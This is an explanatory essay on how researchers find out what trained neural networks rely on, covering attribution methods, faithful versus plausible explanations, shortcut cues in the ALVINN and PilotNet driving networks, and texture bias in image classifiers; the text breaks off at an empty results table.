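# How Researchers Find Out What a Trained Neural Network Relies On

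## How a network learns without written rules, and why the result is hard to read

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers choose the arrangement of these operations but not the numbers used in them. A procedure called training sets those numbers, using examples or practice at a task, and they determine what the program does. Networks now sort photographs, read X-rays, play chess and write text. Nobody wrote down what they respond to, so people have to find out by investigation. *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (Scientific American, 2016) recounts how Dean Pomerleau, who trained a network to steer a vehicle in 1991, discovered only through long testing that it relied on the grass at the roadside.

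Handwritten digits are the usual teaching example, and they show why a programmer would give up on written rules. Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* begins with the obvious rule for a 9, which is a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right. The programmer then has to decide how nearly closed the loop must be and how far the stroke may lean, and there are soon too many exceptions for the rule to work. When such a program mistakes a 4 for a 9, the programmer can at least find the line about loops and see what went wrong. A trained network is far more accurate, but it has no such line for the programmer to check.

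### Units, weights and training

3Blue1Brown's online mathematics lesson *Analyzing our neural network* uses a network small enough to describe in full. Its input is 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28-pixel picture. The input is followed by two layers of 16 units each, then a last layer of 10 units, one for each digit.

A unit is a small calculation. It takes the values from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects another), adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function f:

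x_j = f(w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + b_j)

A common choice for f is ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The result, x_j, is the unit's activation. Activations differ from picture to picture, but the weights stay the same after training. The unit with the highest activation among the last ten gives the answer. The whole network has 12,960 weights and 42 biases, 13,002 numbers in all. It only loosely resembles a brain. The lecture slides of the University of Oxford's *Neural Networks* (2025) describe the brain as an inspiration for the network, not as something it literally models.

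Training starts from random weights, so the first answers are worthless. For a picture of a 3, the wanted output is 1 at the unit for 3 and 0 at the other nine. As 3Blue1Brown sets out the calculation, the error on one picture is the sum of the squared differences between the wanted output and the actual one, and the total error is the average over tens of thousands of pictures. The computer then works out the gradient: for each of the 13,002 numbers, how much the error would change for a very small change in that number. It does so by working backwards from the output layer, a method called backpropagation. It moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats:

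new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

This procedure contains no rules about loops or strokes. When a network learns from practice, a score, such as the result of a game, replaces the labels, but the weights still change in small steps towards a better score.

The finished network labelled about 96% of new pictures correctly. 3Blue1Brown had given it two middle layers in the hope that units in the earlier one would respond to short edges and units in the later one to loops and strokes. But the weights into the earlier layer looked almost random, with some loose blobs. When shown a picture of pure noise, the network confidently answered 5. 3Blue1Brown attributes this to the training, in which every picture showed a centred digit of standard size and the error measure did not reward uncertainty. The 96% accuracy was therefore poor evidence that the network recognised digits in the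 way its designer had in mind.

### Why visible numbers are still hard to read

Anyone with a copy of that network can print all its weights. Thomas Fel, who studies large vision models, objects to the phrase "black box" for this reason. "I think of it more as a glass box," he told Lang (2026), in *A Beautiful Puzzle*. The weights are in plain view, and "we just don't know what it means yet." Understanding a network would mean, for Fel, turning its weights into a description of the computation short enough for a researcher to inspect and criticise. (The phrase has another use. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, contrasts glass box algorithms, which people can follow directly, with algorithms that need explaining.)

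Trained networks are hard to read partly because they are so large. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes its idea of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations. In his sense, a computation is opaque when it has more relevant steps than a human can follow. The small network does 12,960 multiplications to process one digit, and larger networks already had millions of weights a decade ago. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even an expert who understands every kind of step may never get through them all. But size can't be the only reason, because a large payroll program also has more steps than anyone will trace, yet it is easier to read because its programmers named its parts.

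A network's parts have no labels. Training changes all the weights together, so what the network learns from thousands of loops is spread across small adjustments to many of them. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, compared this in Scientific American to remembering a phone number. He said the first digit is probably somewhere in a bunch of synapses, close to the other digits, but no particular string of bits holds it. A single unit may also respond to several unrelated things.

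A network's inputs also make it hard to read. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, contrasts networks with simpler statistical models whose inputs are quantities such as age, heart rate and weight. A doctor can dispute the importance that such a model gives to age, but nobody can do the same for the brightness of a single pixel, because that pixel may be part of an ear in one photograph and part of the sky in the next.

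What a network learns also depends on its training data. A cue is anything in the input that a network could use to reach its answer, and training favours any cue that lowers the error, whether or not the designers intended it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which were smaller, at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore separated them perfectly: shape, number of white pixels, and position. A simple three-layer network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other places.

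Position was a spurious cue here, one that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule that relies on such a cue a shortcut. Researchers usually test a network on collected examples that they held back from training. This test cannot expose a shortcut, because the held-back examples have the same arrangement as the rest, so all three rules get them right. A tester can tell the rules apart only by using pictures that break the link between position and shape, and must already suspect position to make them.

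Position is the wrong rule only because people expect the network to use shape. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right one, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. The design of a network can build in some of this expectation. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights all over a picture, could not have learned the rule about position. More data is less certain to help, because cows mostly stand on grass in large collections of photographs as well as in small ones, and networks have failed to recognise a cow on a beach. Some of the cues that networks use are fine patterns almost invisible to the human eye, so inspecting the data carefully will not reveal all of them.

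Animals, like neural networks, can solve a task using a cue the experimenters didn't intend. Rats in one laboratory seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart similar colours, even though rats have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and when the researchers controlled for smell, the rats could no longer navigate the maze.

All of this applies to people who have the weights. Most people who use a network, or live with its decisions, don't have them and so cannot look inside it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* notes that the same system may be opaque to some users but not others. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), which is about the politics of AI governance, separates opacity that comes from complexity from opacity that serves commercial and political interests, and warns that even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused an output. Disclosure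 would therefore remove only the second kind. A regulator who wants assurance that a model contains no dangerous mechanism faces both kinds, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) judges verifying such claims to be largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. Outsiders can still experiment if the owner lets them submit inputs and see the outputs, but they cannot compute exact gradients, which require the weights.

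### Sensitivity, contribution and reliance

People often ask what a network "looks at" or "attends to", which combines three questions: what the output is sensitive to, what contributed to a particular output, and what the network relies on. The answers can differ even for a model that can be written in one line.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

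C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The gradient of C is 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂. An extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into x₂, and in that sense the output is more sensitive to x₂. Now suppose that the person has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂. The final capital is $115,000, of which x₁ supplied $105,000 and x₂ only $10,000. So x₁ contributed more to this result, although the output is still more sensitive to x₂. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the same distinction for networks that process language. Gradients measure sensitivity, while a gradient multiplied by the input measures what the paper calls saliency.

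Contribution also needs a point of comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of scores, one for each part of the input, relative to a baseline. The baseline is a neutral input that represents the absence of whatever might deserve the credit. For photographs, it is often a black image. The investment example implicitly used a baseline of zero dollars in each investment. If the baseline were instead someone who also holds $100,000 in x₁ but nothing in x₂, x₁ would contribute nothing to the difference.

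A network relies on a cue if changing the cue, and nothing else, changes the network's output. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they deliberately change the cue and observe the output. A cue can span many input values, as grass in a photograph covers thousands of pixels, so changing one pixel doesn't test whether the network relies on grass. People who say a network relies on grass usually also mean that it does so across many photographs, whereas a gradient or an attribution describes one photograph at a time.

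### Two inputs, either of which is enough

For a network proper, take two inputs and a single ReLU:

y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until it reaches 1 and then stays there. One can think of a dog detector that gives its full score as soon as either ear is in view. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use this network to show where common methods fail. Let both inputs be 1, and remove inputs by setting them to 0:

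| x₁ | x₂ | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | ReLU of that | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When both inputs are 1, the total inside the ReLU is −1. A very small change to either input leaves the total negative, so the ReLU still outputs 0 and y doesn't change. Both gradients are therefore 0. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) had already warned that gradient methods mislead in flat regions like this one. Removing only x₁ or only x₂ doesn't change y either, but removing both lowers it from 1 to 0.

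Judging by gradients, neither input matters, and removing one input at a time gives the same result. Yet the two inputs together account for the entire output. No pair of scores can match the effect of every removal, because the scores would have to be 0 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ and also add up to 1. One number per input can't show that the two inputs stand in for each other. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that, for the attribution methods they compared, the scores match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly, with each input adding its share regardless of the others.

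Some methods divide the credit among the inputs instead of predicting the effect of removing each one. Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues, raises all the inputs together from the baseline to their actual values and averages the gradients along the way. In the example, both gradients are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so x₁ and x₂ get ½ each, and the scores add up to the change in y. A rule from game theory switches the inputs on one at a time, credits each with the change it causes, and averages over all possible orders. In the example, whichever input comes first gets all the credit, so the average is again ½ each.

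The two methods disagree on other functions. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline and so determines the output. Averaging over the orders in which the inputs are switched on gives each input ½, because the output stays at zero until both are on. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". Both calculations are correct, but they define importance differently, so a researcher who reports that something is important to a network has chosen a definition, knowingly or not.

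Interventions also require researchers to choose a value to replace each pixel they remove. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with grey squares, and the apparent importance of its regions depended on the size of the squares. Sundararajan and colleagues object that in deletion tests, a network's score may fall merely because the altered picture resembles nothing in its training. Testing reliance as defined means changing only the cue, which is harder in a photograph than in a table of four rows.

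### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation of a network's output, such as a heat map that draws attribution scores over an image, is faithful if it matches what the network does and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for keeping these properties separate, using the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. An explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst outcome, since the judge will act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

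People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people understood the network well enough to recognise a true account of it, they would not have needed the explanation. Explanations can also improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon perform better because they could use the highlights to judge when to trust the answer, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the system reached it.

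A better test deletes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that even this test assumes the parts contribute independently, which isn't true of the two-input network. An explanation that gives ½ to each of that network's inputs divides the total correctly. But the test rejects this explanation if only one input is deleted, because the output doesn't change, and accepts it if both are deleted, because the output collapses.

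Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will pass every such test. An explanation is simpler than the network it describes, so the two must differ on some inputs, and a determined critic will find those inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which tasks and inputs an explanation is close enough to use. A method might work for judging whether film reviews are favourable but fail on question answering, in which case a counterexample from one task would be weak evidence about the other.

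## Road-following networks that steered by grass and lane edges

Dean Pomerleau built the road-following network ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. It steered the Navlab, a converted Chevy van, using pictures from a camera. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version with 960 inputs, one for each pixel of a 30-by-32 picture, a single middle layer of 5 "hidden" units, and 30 output units. It had 4,950 weights, fewer than half as many as the digit network described earlier. The first version of ALVINN had 29 hidden units, and the one that later drove on highways had 4.

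Each output unit stood for a steering direction, from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained the network to produce a "hill" of activation centred on the correct direction, and the target for each unit depended on its distance d from that centre:

x = e^(−d²/10)

If the correct direction lay midway between two units, the target for both was 0.98. The next units out had targets of 0.80, then 0.54, and progressively lower values beyond that. The van steered towards the centre of the resulting peak in the network's output. Because the targets fell gradually, a slight shift of the road in the picture required only a slight change in the output, which made the task easier to learn.

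Training took about five minutes. A person drove at about 4 miles per hour while the network learned to predict the driver's steering from the camera picture. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so this driving alone would have given the network no examples of how to get back there. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted each picture sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction for each shift. The original picture and its 14 shifted copies replaced 15 older pictures in a store of 200. The network then trained once on the whole store, and the cycle ran about 50 times in all.

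This procedure included no description of what a road looks like. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau counted this as an advantage because "the data, not the programmer" determined which parts of the picture mattered. On single-lane roads of constant width, the hidden units learned to respond to road-shaped areas. When the width varied, a typical unit responded to one edge of the road, and on a lined highway the units responded to the painted lines. Because the programmer didn't specify which features to use, the network could also learn to steer by grass.

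### The swerve at the bridge

Pomerleau told Scientific American 25 years later that he was training the system in a Humvee on city streets when it approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. He grabbed the wheel just in time to avoid a crash. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), describes a network trained on two miles of a four-lane divided highway. The network then drove for about four miles, until it came to a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge of the road, where the vehicle swerved dramatically and the safety driver took over. The two accounts may well concern the same bridge, but they differ on the kind of road.

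In his thesis, Pomerleau calls even the 4.0 miles somewhat fortuitous, because that stretch had no guardrails and little traffic. When other vehicles appeared, the network often swerved slightly towards or away from them, depending on how bright they were against the background.

To find the cause, he compared the network's response to two highway pictures. The software had already converted the camera's colours to shades of grey, making pavement bright and grass dark. In the first picture, an ordinary one, the grass formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner, and the network steered in almost the correct direction. The second picture was similar, but a guardrail put a bright triangle in that corner, and the steering was far off. Across a test set of 180 pictures, the average steering error more than doubled on the 32 that contained a guardrail. The network would have driven off the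 road if it had steered through that stretch by itself.

Pomerleau found the reason in the network's weights. Each hidden unit had one weight per pixel, so he could draw its 960 incoming weights as a picture the same shape as the camera image, with white for positive weights, black for negative ones and grey for those near zero. The large weights were in the upper corners, and the centre and bottom of the camera image had little effect on the network's output. Grass had lined the left side of the road throughout training. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the dark triangle of grass in the image and the more the vehicle needed to turn right, so the triangle's size was a good guide to steering. The shifted pictures probably strengthened this link, because they moved the grass along with the road.

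This is good evidence that the network relied on the corner of the picture, but it is not a perfect test of whether it relied on the grass. A guardrail hides dark grass but also adds a bright object, and two photographs taken at different places may differ in other ways. A stricter test would change only the brightness of the grass. The thesis includes a picture altered this way, but only as an example of training material.

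### Varying the road and watching the hidden units

Pictures of weights can be hard to read. One hidden unit seemed to respond to the left edge of the road, but it also had large weights in the far right column of the picture, which puzzled Pomerleau. He therefore developed a more exact method called sensitivity analysis. Unlike a gradient, it varies a whole property of the scene over a wide range. He applied it to the position and heading of single-lane roads, so it was not how he found that the network relied on grass, but it revealed other faults that he could not see in the weight pictures.

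For each position and heading, he recorded the activation of a hidden unit and looked up the weight from that unit to the output unit for the correct steering direction. Multiplying the two gives the unit's contribution to the right answer:

contribution = activation × weight to the correct output

Activations in ALVINN ranged from −1 to 1, so a hidden unit with a negative activation could still support the correct output if the weight connecting them was also negative. For example, an activation of −0.8 and a weight of −0.5 contribute +0.4. The sum of all the hidden units' contributions is the total input to the correct output unit, which shows whether the network as a whole handles that road.

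In one network, two of the four hidden units pushed the correct output down for almost every road, so they appeared harmful. Pomerleau repeated the calculation for a wrong output 15 units away from the correct one and found that the same two hidden units were crucial for keeping it off. He also trained a network on a road without left turns. Its weights looked unremarkable, but the analysis showed that it strongly suppressed the correct output whenever the road required a left turn.

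The method requires a researcher to choose a property that can be varied smoothly. Pomerleau doubted that the method would transfer easily to speech or handwriting. It would also have been a poor way to discover the problem on the highway, because moving the whole road sideways in a picture moves the grass with it, so the two cues stay linked.

### Why more driving would not have helped

Pomerleau thought that training on a longer stretch of road with some bridges in it would not solve the problem, even with unlimited time. Training lowers the total error over all the pictures, and grass is a useful guide in nearly all of them. Suppose that 10 pictures in 1,000 show a bridge, and that using grass lowers the error by 1 unit on each of the other 990 but raises it by 50 on each bridge picture. The total still falls by 490, so the network would still learn to use grass.

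He also considered giving more weight to pictures on which the network and the driver disagreed. But the network would then learn to copy the driver's mistakes, and it would have to see every kind of obstacle at least once. Cutting the connections from the edges of the picture would have required knowing in advance where the unreliable features would appear, which depends on the camera and the road.

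Adding random noise to every pixel was a standard way at the time to stop a network from depending on chance details of its training pictures. Pomerleau tried several amounts of noise, and all of them made the steering worse, especially on the guardrail pictures. The noise hid the thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible, so the network relied more on the grass, the cue he wanted it to stop using.

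The successful method was "structured noise", which imitated objects that come and go beside a road. Three out of every four times a picture was presented, the software altered one patch of it, usually near an upper corner. If the chosen spot already belonged to an object-sized area of even brightness, such as the grass, the software gave that whole area a new random brightness. Otherwise, it added a new patch. To give the patch a realistic shape, the software started from one pixel and added nearby pixels whose connections to a randomly chosen hidden unit had similar weights. The weights already followed the slant of lane lines and road edges, so the new patches did too, and some looked much like a passing car. The correct steering direction stayed the same whether the grass was dark, bright or hidden, so relying on the grass no longer helped the network.

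After this training, the weights from the upper corners were small. The hidden units responded mainly to the line along the left side of the lane and only weakly to the dashed line on the right, which other cars often hid. The steering error on the guardrail pictures was not significantly different from the error on the whole test set. On the same highway, the network crossed the bridge that had ended the earlier run and drove 21.2 miles without human intervention, averaging 45 miles per hour. The run ended when the road changed width.

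The test pictures are better evidence than the comparison between 21.2 miles and 4.0. Both networks steered on the same pictures, whereas 21.2 miles was the best of a few runs, and two others were slightly over 10 miles. The fix depended on Pomerleau's knowledge of driving. He put most of the noise in the upper corners because things at the roadside change more than the lane ahead, and he acknowledged that his noise model left out cars directly in front, which hide the middle of the picture.

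### PilotNet and its heat map

NVIDIA, the chip company, took up the same approach in 2015 with far larger networks. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) trace their system, PilotNet, back to ALVINN and to DAVE, a small robot car that seemed to drive towards the sun whenever the sun was low. PilotNet also learned from human drivers, with shifted pictures added to its training. The early version output a single number, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn.

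Pictures of the weights no longer help with a network like this. PilotNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer before. Each small set of weights in a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Since the same weights apply all over the picture, they cannot reveal whether the network depends on the upper left corner. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, used the activations instead. Their method makes a heat map for one picture at a time:

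1. Run the picture through the network and, in each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps into one grid.
2. Take the grid from the last convolutional layer and enlarge it to the size of the grid below, using a fixed operation that spreads each value over the area it came from.
3. Multiply the two grids, position by position. The product is a mask.
4. Enlarge the mask to the size of the next grid down, multiply again, and continue until the mask is as large as the original picture.
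5. Rescale the mask to run from 0 to 1 and lay it over the picture.

If A₅ is the averaged grid of the last convolutional layer and M₅ = A₅, each step down is:

M(k−1) = enlarge(M(k)) × A(k−1)

A region lights up only if every layer is active there. If the averages at one spot are 2, 3 and 0 in three successive layers, their product is 0. *VisualBackProp* (2016) introduced the method, based on the intuition that deeper feature maps contain less information that is irrelevant to the output. The earlier layers supply the sharp outlines that the deeper layers' small grids lack.

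The maps highlighted lane lines and the lower parts of cars but left out a crosswalk line that ran across the road. On a street without markings, they highlighted the parked cars, and on another road, the grass at the edge of the pavement. Bojarski and colleagues took this as a sign that PilotNet used the same cues as a human driver. The grass makes that hard to judge from the map alone, because its edge is a good guide on an unmarked road but the grass was a spurious cue on Pomerleau's highway, and highlighted grass would look much the same in both cases.

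Another gap in the method is that its calculation uses nothing from the three fully connected layers, which turn what the network has detected into a steering command. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) objects that the highlighted region can therefore hardly be called the one that contributes to the output. The objection seems right, because the heat map would not change if someone swapped those three layers for others that steered the opposite way. Heat maps based on gradients at least take the output into account.

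### Moving the highlighted pixels

Bojarski and colleagues also tested the heat maps by experiment. They split each picture into two parts. The first contained every pixel above a threshold on the heat map, widened by a margin of 30 pixels, and the second contained everything else. They then shifted only the first part sideways, only the second part, or the whole picture. They fed each shifted version to PilotNet and recorded how much the steering changed, taking the median over 200 pictures.

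Moving the highlighted part of the picture changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as moving the whole picture. Moving the rest had a much smaller effect. This intervention answers part of the objection about the last three layers, because the measured steering has passed through them. The regions that the formula selected contained most of what affected the steering, even if the formula leaves something out.

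Those regions may not have been very selective. Early versions of PilotNet received pictures of 209 by 65 pixels, according to the 2020 report by Bojarski and colleagues, so a margin of 30 pixels is nearly half the height of the picture. A few thin lane lines widened that much could cover a large share of it. The 2017 paper doesn't report that share, or any test that shifted a region of the same size chosen in another way, such as a band across the middle of the road. Without that comparison, the size of the area moved could explain part of the result.

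The test also moved all the highlighted objects at once, so it doesn't show whether the network relied on a lane line, a parked car or a strip of grass. It also doesn't show whether a cue is good or spurious. If the test had been applied to Pomerleau's first highway network, with a heat map that correctly highlighted the grass, shifting the grass would have changed the steering much more than shifting the rest. The heat map would have passed, but the network would still have swerved at the bridge. A median over 200 pictures can also hide the rare failures that cause crashes on the road.

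### A network that improved only in simulation

PilotNet's designers later had to find a spurious cue that their own network was using. They tested new versions in a simulator built from video of real drives. When the simulated car strayed from the real car's path, the simulator warped the recorded picture to show the view from the new position. For years, results in the simulator matched those on the road. Then, in mid-2019, the average distance between failures kept rising in simulation, but driving on real roads became less stable.

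Bojarski and colleagues got their first clue when their simulator tests accidentally included some recordings in which the human driver changed lanes. Networks trained only to stay in their lane performed perfect lane changes. They could only have been following the human driver's path, though the simulated car was supposed to be steering by the road.

The warping revealed where the human driver's path was. It treated the world as flat, so anything that stood up from the ground, such as a lamppost, came out distorted, and the distortion grew as the simulated car moved away from the recorded path. The training pictures had been warped the same way, with the human driver's path as the right answer, so a network could do well by steering in whichever direction reduced the distortion. In the simulator this brought the car back to the human's path and earned a high score, but images of a real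 road have no such distortion. The engineers unintentionally made the problem worse by keeping the adjustments that raised the simulator score, which selected for networks that used the trick. Bojarski and colleagues saw the effect even on artificial pictures of a completely flat world, which suggests that some traces of warping were too faint for people to notice.

They confirmed the explanation with a test designed for it. A driver took the same New Jersey highway twice, once close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right edge of the same lane. The simulator then ran the network on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should take the same line in both runs, while one that steers by the distortions should drift towards the side where the human drove. The score for this drift is:

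score = ½ × | (y_L − y_avg) / h_L + (y_R − y_avg) / h_R | × 100%

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the two runs, y_avg is the average of the two, and h_L and h_R are the human driver's distances. Distances to the left are positive. If the human drove 1 metre to either side and the network 0.5 metres to either side, the score is 50%. If the network also kept a constant 0.3 metres too far left, its distances would be 0.8 and −0.2, but the score would still be 50% because the formula subtracts the constant offset. The score measures only how much the network follows the human's path, not how well it drives.

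Networks optimised for the simulator often scored above 50%. Training on lane centres that people had marked by hand, instead of on the driver's path, fixed this. Drivers wander to either side of the centre more or less at random, so the distortions no longer indicated the right answer. Scores fell below 5%, and Bojarski and colleagues report excellent driving on the road, but they give no figure for that comparison.

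By then, NVIDIA's test cars had a monitor that displayed the heat map as they drove, but the account of the discovery doesn't mention it. The heat map might not have helped, because it only shows which parts of the image the network relies on. If the network were responding to the faint warping of a lane line, the map could still highlight the lane line, just as it would if the network were using the line as intended.

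### Spurious cues in recent driving networks

Researchers now often call this problem causal confusion when it arises in imitation learning, which means learning to copy an expert's actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) repeats the standard example from older work, in which a network sees both the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of a hazard, but in the recordings a lit brake light is usually followed by more braking, so the network may learn to brake because the light is on.

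A car's own motion can have the same effect as the light. *CausalVAD* (2026) points out that past speed and acceleration are highly predictive of what the expert driver will do next, so a network can match the recordings without using the scene ahead. Pomerleau had dealt with a smaller version of this problem in the first ALVINN. One of the network's outputs indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and the network received that value back as an input with the next picture. The correct value rarely changed between pictures, so the network could have just copied it. Pomerleau prevented this by feeding in random values early in training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) recounts that the designers of a later system, ChauffeurNet, used a similar remedy, randomly leaving out past motion during training.

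Common ways of scoring these networks can miss the problem. One popular test compares the path a network plans with the path the human driver took in the recording. *Driving on Memory* (2026) notes that a simple network called AD-MLP exposed a weakness in this test on nuScenes, a widely used collection of drives, where a network could score well without perceiving the traffic around it. Much of nuScenes is straightforward driving, where carrying on as before is usually right. AD-MLP failed on a newer benchmark, Bench2Drive, in which the network controls a simulated car through 44 kinds of interactive situation. Bench2Drive is a better test, although a simulator can introduce cues of its own, as PilotNet's history shows.

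Researchers can also plant a spurious cue themselves. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses simulated drives in which small icons along the top of each picture match the expert's action. The icons have no effect on the car or the traffic, so a network that depends on them has learned something useless for driving. The researchers know exactly what the cue is and can compare training with and without it, which Pomerleau could not do with the grass. But a method that stops a network from relying on the icons may not stop it from relying on a cue that nobody planted.

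*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) addresses the harder case of a finished network whose spurious cues are unknown. It argues that if a cue always accompanies the right action in the data, no statistics drawn from that data can distinguish it from a true cause. Its proposed audit therefore uses outside knowledge, in the form of a physical model of driving. The audit measures how heavily the network relies on each item in the scene and flags any heavily used item that should not matter according to the physical model. The accuracy of that model limits the accuracy of the audit. Pomerleau used the same kind of outside knowledge when he decided that the roadside was less trustworthy than the lane.

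Researchers have added a language model to some newer systems to interpret the scene, hoping it will reason about causes. These systems have scored better in simulated driving. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is unclear whether the gains come from such reasoning or from shortcuts in the language itself, because the usual driving scores cannot distinguish between the two.

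## Whether image classifiers go by shape or by texture

A modern image classifier, a network that names the object in a photograph, may have 25 million weights, too many for researchers to understand by viewing them as pictures, as Pomerleau did. They can still test the network without examining its weights, as with the stars and moons, by showing it images in which different cues lead to different answers.

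*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared two explanations of how convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects. The usual explanation was that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The other was that they go by texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or skin. There was already some evidence for texture. One network could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fitted together. Its five best guesses still included the right label for 70% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories.

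Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture by using black silhouettes and line drawings. Networks did much worse on these than people did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so their low scores might have come from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than the missing texture. A better test needed pictures that still looked fairly natural but had the shape of one object and the texture of another.

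### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos and colleagues made these cue-conflict images by style transfer, which combines two pictures using the activations of a trained network. From a photograph of an object, the method keeps the activations in their places, which preserves the layout. From a photograph of a texture, it keeps only how strongly each pair of feature maps is active together over the whole picture:

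G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) · F_j(p)

Here F_i(p) is the activation of feature map i at position p. Summing over all positions discards information about where each feature appeared. A computer then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the picture matches the layout of the first photograph and the totals of the second. The result might be a cat shape with the texture of elephant skin.

Geirhos and colleagues made the hybrid images from 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The texture for an animal was a close-up of its skin or fur, and the texture for a bottle was a photograph of many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study classified every source photograph correctly, so a wrong answer on a hybrid could not be due to a source photograph that the network was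 unable to classify. The researchers made five hybrids for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total, and left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category, such as a cat with cat fur.

Ten people saw each hybrid for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks received the same images, and the researchers translated their 1,000 ImageNet labels into the 16 categories. For a cat with elephant skin, "cat" counted as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. Any other answer dropped out of the score:

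shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Texture bias is one minus shape bias. Researchers still use the shape-bias ratio, for example in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). People who were told to ignore shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. In another control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut texture photographs to the outline of an object and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images.

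### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues altered ImageNet to find out whether the texture bias came from the networks' design or their training data. They gave each photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, but kept the photograph's original label. This made texture useless for predicting the label, much as Pomerleau's random patches had made grass useless for steering. The network restricted to 9-by-9 patches reached only 10% accuracy on the altered pictures, which confirms that small patches no longer contained enough information to classify them reliably.

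A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81% instead of 22%. Geirhos and colleagues had used different style-transfer methods for the training and test images, so the increase did not simply come from familiarity with how the test images were made. The same design can evidently learn to favour either cue, depending on the data.

The effects on accuracy and robustness varied more. The corruption error below averages a network's errors over 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, blur and snow, so lower is better.

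| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
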